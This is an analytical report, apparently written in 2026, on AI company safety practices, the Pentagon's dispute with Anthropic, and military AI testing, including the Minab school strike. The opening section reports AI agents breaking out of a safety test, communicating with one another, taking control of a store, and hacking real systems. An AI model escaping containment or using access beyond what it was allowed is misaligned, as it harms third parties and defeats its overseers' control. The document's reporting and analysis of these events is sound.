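Nobody has shown that haste caused the break-in. The best evidence that it did is that OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken control of the store. A company under less pressure might have waited until it understood how they had done it. But OpenAI says the leaders who handle such incidents did not yet realize that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. If so, poor communication inside the company is at least as good an explanation. The model mainly responsible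 was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch of that model depended on the test. Wijk and colleagues could not settle this because their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own handling of the case.

The break-in was therefore a failure to contain a model during a safety test, and does not show that competition led OpenAI to release a model too early. It could still count as rushed development if OpenAI knew that its test environment was unsafe and carried on to save time.

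California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety, and he wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state says the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But a company can ignore a foreseeable danger because it is in a hurry, badly organised or trying to save money, and the state could win its case without showing which reason applied.

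OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake. Similar failures at several companies could mean that competition is making them all hurry, or that nobody yet knows how to contain such capable models.

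### The staff who resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could lead to human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and publicly called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

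Robinson's criticism deserves extra weight because of his job, but a broken culture could mean many things besides rushed testing. Public resignations are also a biased sample of staff opinion, since employees who are satisfied with the precautions have no reason to resign publicly.

Employees who leave may slow a company down as well as expose its problems. By August OpenAI had also lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work that month. A company that depends on a few experts can lose more if they leave than if it launches late, provided that enough of them care about safety and could work elsewhere.

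### Mythos and the evidence for restraint

The clearest case of a company holding back a model it could have sold is Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and maintainers of critical software, which let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same help. OpenAI also paused twice that year, which is further evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept delay.

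The decision on Mythos cost Anthropic some sales, but it is hard to say how many. The selected users were still customers or partners, and the announcement advertised how capable the model was. The restraint was also temporary. By June Anthropic had released a public version, Fable 5, which the US government then restricted for a time.

Even so, if competition simply made companies reckless, we would not expect one to keep its most capable model from most buyers. A more plausible theory is that companies hold back when the danger is specific and they can explain it to customers, as with a model that finds flaws in widely used software. A vaguer worry about how a model might behave in a year is much easier to put aside when a rival is about to launch.

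### Four explanations for an early release

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish race dynamics, which push companies to deploy before adequate testing, from corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks for profit. A rule that binds every competitor would help in a race but would not make an indifferent company care. Companies may also release models too early because investors press them to or because they honestly disagree about the danger.

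| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Short testing even when no rival is close | Against: OpenAI reportedly reviewed GPT-4 for longer, when it had a large lead |
| Investors | Hurried launches before share sales | Against: OpenAI paused work while preparing to sell shares |
| Fear of a less careful rival | More testing once rivals verifiably do the same | Untested: Anthropic has promised this in writing |
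| Honest disagreement about risk | Experts with the same evidence reach different conclusions | For: Anthropic reports that its tests are often ambiguous |

None of this evidence is decisive. The August pause is weak evidence against pressure from investors, because a company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid another scandal. Anthropic may also be using its rivals as an excuse for its policy change. Its recommendation that third parties judge the safety of all frontier developers counts slightly in its favour, since a company that only wanted speed would have little reason to recommend this.

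The explanations can also work together. When test results are ambiguous, a manager who wants to launch can honestly conclude that a model is safe enough, so a commercial motive can affect the decision without anyone lying or breaking a rule. Anthropic and OpenAI, which disagreed in August about the need for a pause, had different models and had suffered different failures, so both may have been right. Freedman expected the length of any slowdown to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own models are safe. Market pressure can influence the decision more when safety is harder to verify.

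Comparing many launches by the same company would help to separate these explanations. If the company tests similar models for less time whenever a rival has announced a release date, competition is probably the cause. If its testing time stays the same whether it is ahead or behind, profit or a settled view of the risk is more likely. Internal documents would be better evidence, especially if they recorded why a manager refused a request for more testing and whether the manager mentioned a rival. OpenAI might have to hand over such documents if California's lawsuit goes far enough.

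## How the US government used its powers over AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the US government threatened to compel the AI developer Anthropic to serve the armed forces, then shut it out of defence work, and later ordered it to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. Two courts ruled on the attempt to shut it out, under different laws, and reached opposite results.

### Two limits in a contract

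US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts. From March 2025 Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and a Pentagon agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting AI kill people without a human decision.

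These limits existed only in the contract. Claude Gov had no filter that could enforce them, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked the model to do. If officials had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it only from the press or an informant.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Dario Amodei argued that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude might collect more of it than its user intended. He also considered Claude too unreliable to kill people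 without supervision.

Michael later told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier to respond. The Pentagon's argument is stronger on who should decide than on whether Claude was ready. An elected government, unlike a company, is accountable for how it fights, but that does not make a language model reliable enough to choose targets. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

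In January 2026 a Pentagon memorandum required "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

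### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It no longer allows the president to take property.

It is doubtful that the Act would have given Hegseth what he wanted. The rules let a supplier refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not sell the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that it had never sold Claude to the military without a usage policy. The government could have answered that the exception for terms of sale is about prices and payment, and that it wanted the same software it already had. No court has ruled on the question because Hegseth did not carry out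 the threat. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of a ban.

A compulsory order would also have worked better for an existing model than for a future one. Most software companies can patch a product after delivery, but Anthropic has to train a new Claude. The Pentagon could perhaps have made the company hand over its current version on new terms. But the Pentagon would have needed researchers willing to work on a better version for the following year, and some of them had joined Anthropic because of its views on safety.

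Amodei publicly refused the ultimatum on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. A smaller company with no other large customers might well have given in.

### The ban and the designation

The government responded with three measures:

- On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.
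- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, under two separate laws. This excluded its products from the military's sensitive computer systems, whether Anthropic or another contractor supplied them.

The second measure would have done the most damage. Most large technology companies sell something to the armed forces, so a literal reading would have cut Anthropic off from many of its customers and perhaps from companies that supply its computing power. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it, but before any court could intervene, defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with the company. Anthropic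 estimated that the measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Federal agencies moved just as quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. For four weeks, the post had much the same practical effect as a law. A company that needs new contracts or investors may not survive long enough to benefit from winning in court, so the government's informal power is larger than its legal power.

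### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two supply chain laws provide for different kinds of review. The California case covered the presidential ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under Section 3252, a 2010 procurement law. That law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Congress was thinking of malicious code and counterfeit parts, and in its 2012 instructions the Pentagon described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups.

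The law requires the Secretary to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, then explain to committees of Congress which alternatives the Pentagon considered. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Hegseth discussed no alternatives in his letters to Congress, and the assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time.

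Judge Rita Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but prevented the government from doing more than an unhappy customer normally could.

Her final judgment of 27 August went further. By then the government had changed its account of the danger. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach a model once the model is running on the military's systems, and the government did not contradict it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin answered that any AI supplier could do this, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before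 using it and decides when to install it. Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in that officials did not trust it, largely because of what it had said in public.

Lin therefore held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for protected speech. The timing supported her, because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Michael wrote his four-page justification one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to silence criticism of the president would be unlawful.

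Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the designation, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. But she rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, finding that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked authority for the order. Anthropic had relied on *Youngstown*, the case that ended Truman's steel seizure, but declining to buy a product is very different from taking over a steel mill. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

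### Why a supplier could not be both essential and a saboteur

On 24 February Hegseth had offered two alternatives that depended on contradictory beliefs about Anthropic. To make Anthropic keep supplying Claude under the Defense Production Act, he would have had to treat Claude as essential to national defence. Section 3252 required him to believe that Anthropic was an adversary that might sabotage military systems, in which case he would not have wanted to force it to supply more software.

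Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that the stated fear was not genuine, and she found other contradictions like it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Hegseth had also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the White House discussed working with the company on the model.

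The government could have made a more consistent argument, that dependence itself creates the risk. An army that relies heavily on a product may worry that the supplier will withhold it, as a country may worry about relying on oil from an unfriendly neighbour. This argument would explain why Hegseth considered both measures. It doesn't fit Section 3252, which is about sabotage by an adversary, but it fits the second supply chain law much better.

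### The Washington ruling

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic asked that court to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On 8 April the court refused, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. In refusing, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

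The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The employees had an obvious interest in the case, since the government could take similar action against their own companies.

On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its use. In his reading, the person needs no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

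Katsas accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch off a model already in use. But the military would need new versions, and Anthropic's training determines how they behave. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. He also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy on AI safety. Lin had concluded the opposite from largely the same events.

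| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What the risk is | Sabotage or similar covert acts | Manipulation that denies the product's use, with any motive |
| Where a company can challenge it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic in 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The rulings conflict on free speech and, to some extent, on notice, but they do not strictly contradict each other on what the laws mean. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, and that the 2018 law is broader. On notice, Lin relied on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit had said that Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company, should have had notice beforehand. A month later, the same court held that Anthropic's notice could wait because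 the Pentagon needed to move quickly.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that manipulation must involve deception, because the 2018 law lists it alongside sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. In her view, the term does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

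Henderson's reading seems better, because the majority's has no obvious limit. Almost every software licence restricts how the customer may use the product, and almost every supplier changes its product between versions. If those two facts together make a supplier a security risk, the Secretary can exclude nearly any software company that will not accept his terms. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors. But even on the majority's reading, the law only allows the government to stop using a product and doesn't let the Secretary take one.

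Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

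### Whether the fighting caused the dispute

The dates do not support very well the idea that war led the government to put pressure on an AI company in this case, although the words "active military conflict" suggest it. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use in autumn 2025. The first military operation that features in the case came later, on 3 January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the role Anthropic's technology had played in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

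Michael's memorandum of 2 March lists his complaints in the order in which he thought the risk had grown: the contract terms, the supposed role in approving operations, the hostile publicity, and finally the executive's question "during a time of active military operations". In his own account, then, the fighting made an existing quarrel worse. Hegseth's public statement on 27 February was mostly about who should control the military's decisions, a matter of principle that would have come up in peacetime too.

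The prospect of fighting may still have made officials impatient. A three-day deadline is strange for a dispute that had gone on for months, and a planned operation would explain it. But the government never showed the California court any urgent need, and it had other suppliers to choose from. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

The conflict helped the government more once the dispute reached the courts. It was central to the appeals court's refusal in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The September ruling excused the lack of advance notice because of the need for speed, and deferred to Hegseth partly because of the danger to military operations. The war did not persuade every judge. Lin had blocked the other measures only two weeks before the April order. But if a limited conflict can influence an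 appeals court this much, a major war would probably leave AI companies with very little chance of winning an early injunction.

The government also responded differently than it had in the 1940s. When the S. A. Woods Company defied the War Labor Board in 1942, Roosevelt seized its plant. When Anthropic openly defied Secretary of War Pete Hegseth over a technology that an appeals court called vital, the government dropped the company as a supplier. Shell factories were scarce in 1942, but in February 2026 Hegseth believed he could buy similar technology elsewhere.

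### The June order against two models

On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was disabling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. A company that sells access over the internet cannot easily check every user's nationality, so the practical way to obey was to switch the models off for everyone. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, which would include many researchers at American AI companies.

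The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Using one to cut off every foreigner from a commercial AI model was unprecedented.

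Anthropic said that the reported weaknesses in its safeguards were minor and common to other companies' models. If that is true, the order is hard to justify as a safety measure, because it left equally vulnerable models on sale. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out a company it had already quarrelled with. That suspicion is reasonable given the February posts, but outsiders cannot test it because the order is secret. Officials may have had classified evidence that the weaknesses were worse than Anthropic believed, or they may have worried about these models in particular because the models were so good at finding software flaws.

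The restriction was temporary, and Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. But while the order remained secret, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had removed a real danger or the government had changed its mind. Other developers could not learn which safeguards they would need to avoid a similar restriction.

This power is easier for a government to use than the supply chain laws because it doesn't require a contract with the company, findings for Congress or a public announcement. The 2018 export law also exempts such decisions from the statute that courts normally use to review federal agencies' decisions, and that Lin had used to strike down the Section 3252 designation. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but while it waited for a ruling it would have to keep its models offline or risk prosecution.

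The order also complicates the idea that rivalry between states makes governments careless about AI. In May 2025, the Trump administration withdrew President Biden's broader export rule for AI, saying it would hold back American innovation. A year later, it stopped the sale of two leading American models because it thought their safeguards were too weak, which gave foreign competitors an opening, at least briefly. Between February and June, the administration had demanded fewer limits on its own use of AI and stricter limits on everyone else's. A state would have reason to make both demands if it wanted a powerful technology for itself and feared what others would do with it.

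### Public shares and the powers left unused

While these disputes continued, officials also discussed owning part of the AI companies. In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake, after the government had excluded one competitor from defence work and led it to switch off its newest models. OpenAI would have had good reason to protect itself from similar treatment, though no evidence shows that this was its motive.

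It is less clear how the government would pay for a stake. It got its Intel shares by converting grants it had already promised, mostly under a law on chip manufacturing. AI developers have no comparable grants, so the government would need money from Congress or a company willing to give its shares away. A company that gave away shares under the threat of export orders and procurement bans would not be choosing entirely freely, which would make it harder to tell an investment from a seizure.

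A small stake in an AI company would add little to the government's control and might restrain officials. If the government had held 5 per cent of Anthropic in February, the ban would have reduced the value of its own shares. But the government would also have a reason to favour companies it held shares in over their rivals, and it could easily use the supply chain laws to do so.

The government never tried to use its strongest power, which comes from a 1916 provision older than the lapsed part of the Defense Production Act. In wartime, or when war is imminent, the provision lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill military orders. The government must pay the owner fair compensation. Presidents used this power in both world wars. It covers factories that make arms and other military supplies, so a court would have to decide whether it also covers a data centre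 or a file of model weights.

Compensation could be another obstacle. Buying a company worth $1 trillion would cost roughly as much as a recent annual US defence budget. A temporary seizure would be much cheaper, because the government would pay only for its use of the company. But Wilson based compensation for the railroads on their average past income. That formula would give almost nothing to an AI company that had been losing money while its value rose sharply, so its owners would sue for more.

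### Partial control without a takeover

None of the government's actions in 2026 was a takeover. Anthropic's owners kept the company, its staff worked for the same managers, and no official gained the right to direct its research. The June order gave the government the final say over who could use two models for a limited time, which is partial control of access. In February, the government tried to control permitted uses and failed with Anthropic, though the Pentagon could turn to suppliers that had not objected. The government came closest to a takeover when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have forced the company to keep working on the government's terms.

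Partial control was more attractive than seizure for practical reasons. Trump and Hegseth imposed their ban in an afternoon, and the export order took effect the day Anthropic announced it. Neither required compensation or a vote in Congress. Both also left Anthropic's managers running the company, so the government did not have to find replacements.

These methods put pressure on a company only if the government can do without it, and that can change quickly. In April, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos, which was better at finding software flaws than any other model. Only weeks earlier, the Pentagon, which includes the agency, had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government needed the model and Anthropic was willing to supply it, so officials worked around their own ban. A seizure would be most likely if a company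 refused to supply a model that the government could not replace, but there was no example of this in 2026.

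## How the US military's drive for speed treated testing

The memorandum that required "any lawful use" wording in the Pentagon's AI contracts was mainly an order to move faster. Pete Hegseth signed it on 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the United States went to war with Iran, and named testing among the obstacles he wanted to remove. Of all public documents, it comes closest to an order to rush frontier AI.

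### What Hegseth ordered in January

In the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean that a model pursues the goals its makers intended, so he may have been accepting the risk that models would misbehave. Officials also use it for getting different offices to agree, and he may have been accepting only untidy coordination. The second reading is possible because the surrounding sentences concern cycle times and adoption rates. Under either reading, he ranked delay as the greater danger.

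He also told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Developers test their models before release, but mainly for ordinary customers' uses. The military would have a month to learn how a model behaves with classified data, inside a targeting program or under attack by enemy hackers. Its testers could have about 60 days if a company handed over the model 30 days before release, as a June executive order invites companies to do.

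Hegseth then listed the "blockers" to eliminate. They included obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring, as well as "test and evaluation and certification" and authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. Officials were to judge risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. The board belongs to the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. Three days later, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

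Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was an extraordinary pace for a department that had spent years building its testing system. She also pointed out that Hegseth had not mentioned compensating controls, the substitute precautions that usually accompany a waiver. An official who waives a test might limit the software to a few trained users until someone has run the test.

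Hegseth wanted to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", which means giving AI to users, collecting their feedback within days and updating the AI quickly. He asked for figures on deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not for a count of errors or accidents.

### What the board cannot waive

Congress has written some tests into law, and the board has no power over those. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major weapon from going beyond low-rate production until the military has finished initial operational testing, which tries the weapon in realistic conditions. Another section requires survivability and lethality tests before full-scale production. Neither provision helps much with frontier AI, because a language model that the Pentagon buys as a service is not a major weapon programme and has no production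 run to delay until testing is finished.

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, are policy, not law. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. The Deputy Secretary can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported. According to the same article, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Since December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* has required the department to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, so lawmakers can object only after a waiver has been granted.

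Congress also ordered the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the method for these assessments is not due until June 2027 and the first assessments are not due until January 2028. The lead among American models has changed about every three months, so a military that kept to Hegseth's schedule could adopt about eight successive leading models before it had to assess any.

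| Check | Basis | Can the board waive it? | Does it cover a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational, survivability and lethality tests of major weapons | Law | No | Rarely |
| Notice to Congress of an autonomous weapons waiver | Law | No | Only as part of such a weapon |
| Assessment of AI systems with at least 500 users a year | Law | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Policy | The Deputy Secretary can | Only as part of such a weapon |
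| Most other software tests and network approvals | Mostly policy | Mostly yes | Yes |

The last row matters most for frontier AI, and the board has the most freedom there. The board has not published a list of its waivers, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has used them.

### A smaller testing office

Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing. On 27 May 2025, he wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant functions that hindered rapid deployment of the best systems. The order reduced the office from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

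A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The cyber assessment team fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. The testing office also shortened its list of weapon programmes from 265 to 173, but in January 2026 it still had 3.8 programmes per civilian post, compared with about 3.0 before the cut.

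The office's staff described a worse situation than the ratio of 3.8 suggests. They told the GAO that they had received more programmes than before, or programmes they lacked the expertise to judge, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also feared that the armed services would use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. However, the GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

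Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) were less alarmed at the time. They said the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, because the armed services run most of the tests themselves. This argument is reasonable for tanks and missiles, which the services have decades of practice testing, but weaker for language models, because nobody has much practice testing them and a second opinion is worth more.

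Like the January memorandum, the cut was a peacetime decision. It came nine months before the war with Iran, and Hegseth justified it on grounds of efficiency and speed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the administration then requested about two-thirds less money for the office in its next budget.

### AI in the war with Iran

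Some models reached users quickly. In December 2025 Hegseth opened GenAI.mil, with a version of Google's Gemini, to the Pentagon's military and civilian staff of about three million, and in January he announced that xAI's Grok would join it within weeks. But five months after the January memorandum, the White House was still ordering agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, so meeting the 30-day target was evidently not yet routine.

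The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets. This Palantir program combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024. Commanders could ask the combined system for a list of missile batteries or radar stations, choose the weapon and unit to strike each one, and get a new list after the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority.

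By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always make the final decision to fire (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

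On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. The building had once belonged to a military base. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed bright walls and a football pitch. Some American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

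Officials disagree about how far AI was to blame. In March some told the New York Times that human error was the cause and that new technology was unlikely to be. In September American media reported that Pentagon investigators had named over-reliance on AI as a cause, alongside poor intelligence and old images. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to reporting relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

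If the September reports are right, the users relied on a check that the software did not perform. Testers could have found this before the war by putting outdated records into a realistic exercise and watching whether the software or the staff caught them. Operational testing uses ordinary soldiers and messy data to find such problems, which is why a developer's own tests of its model cannot replace it.

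But there is no evidence that anyone skipped such a test because of the January memorandum. Maven dates from 2017, and Claude was added to it before Hegseth took office. A clearer case of a dropped precaution involved staffing. Erfan's summary lists staffing cuts among the causes and describes the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians as gutted. This gives some support to claim 4 and fits the expectation that an army under pressure would first give up the safeguards that protect outsiders.

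Checking targets would have taken few people compared with the campaign as a whole. Spending an extra hour on each of 340 targets a day would take about 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The true number would be higher, since commanders consider more targets than they strike, and analysts need training. Speed matters for a missile launcher that may move within the hour, but much less for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

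Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A wartime failure made the military more careful, but only after people had died.

### Ukraine and Israel

Ukraine has made the front line part of its testing system. In July 2025 Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, invited foreign companies to send new weapons for Ukrainian units to try in combat and report on. AI-guided systems were among its priorities. The arrangement replaces some testing before use with testing during use, which a country fighting for survival may have good reason to accept. But a drone developer in Ukraine said the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting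 push*.

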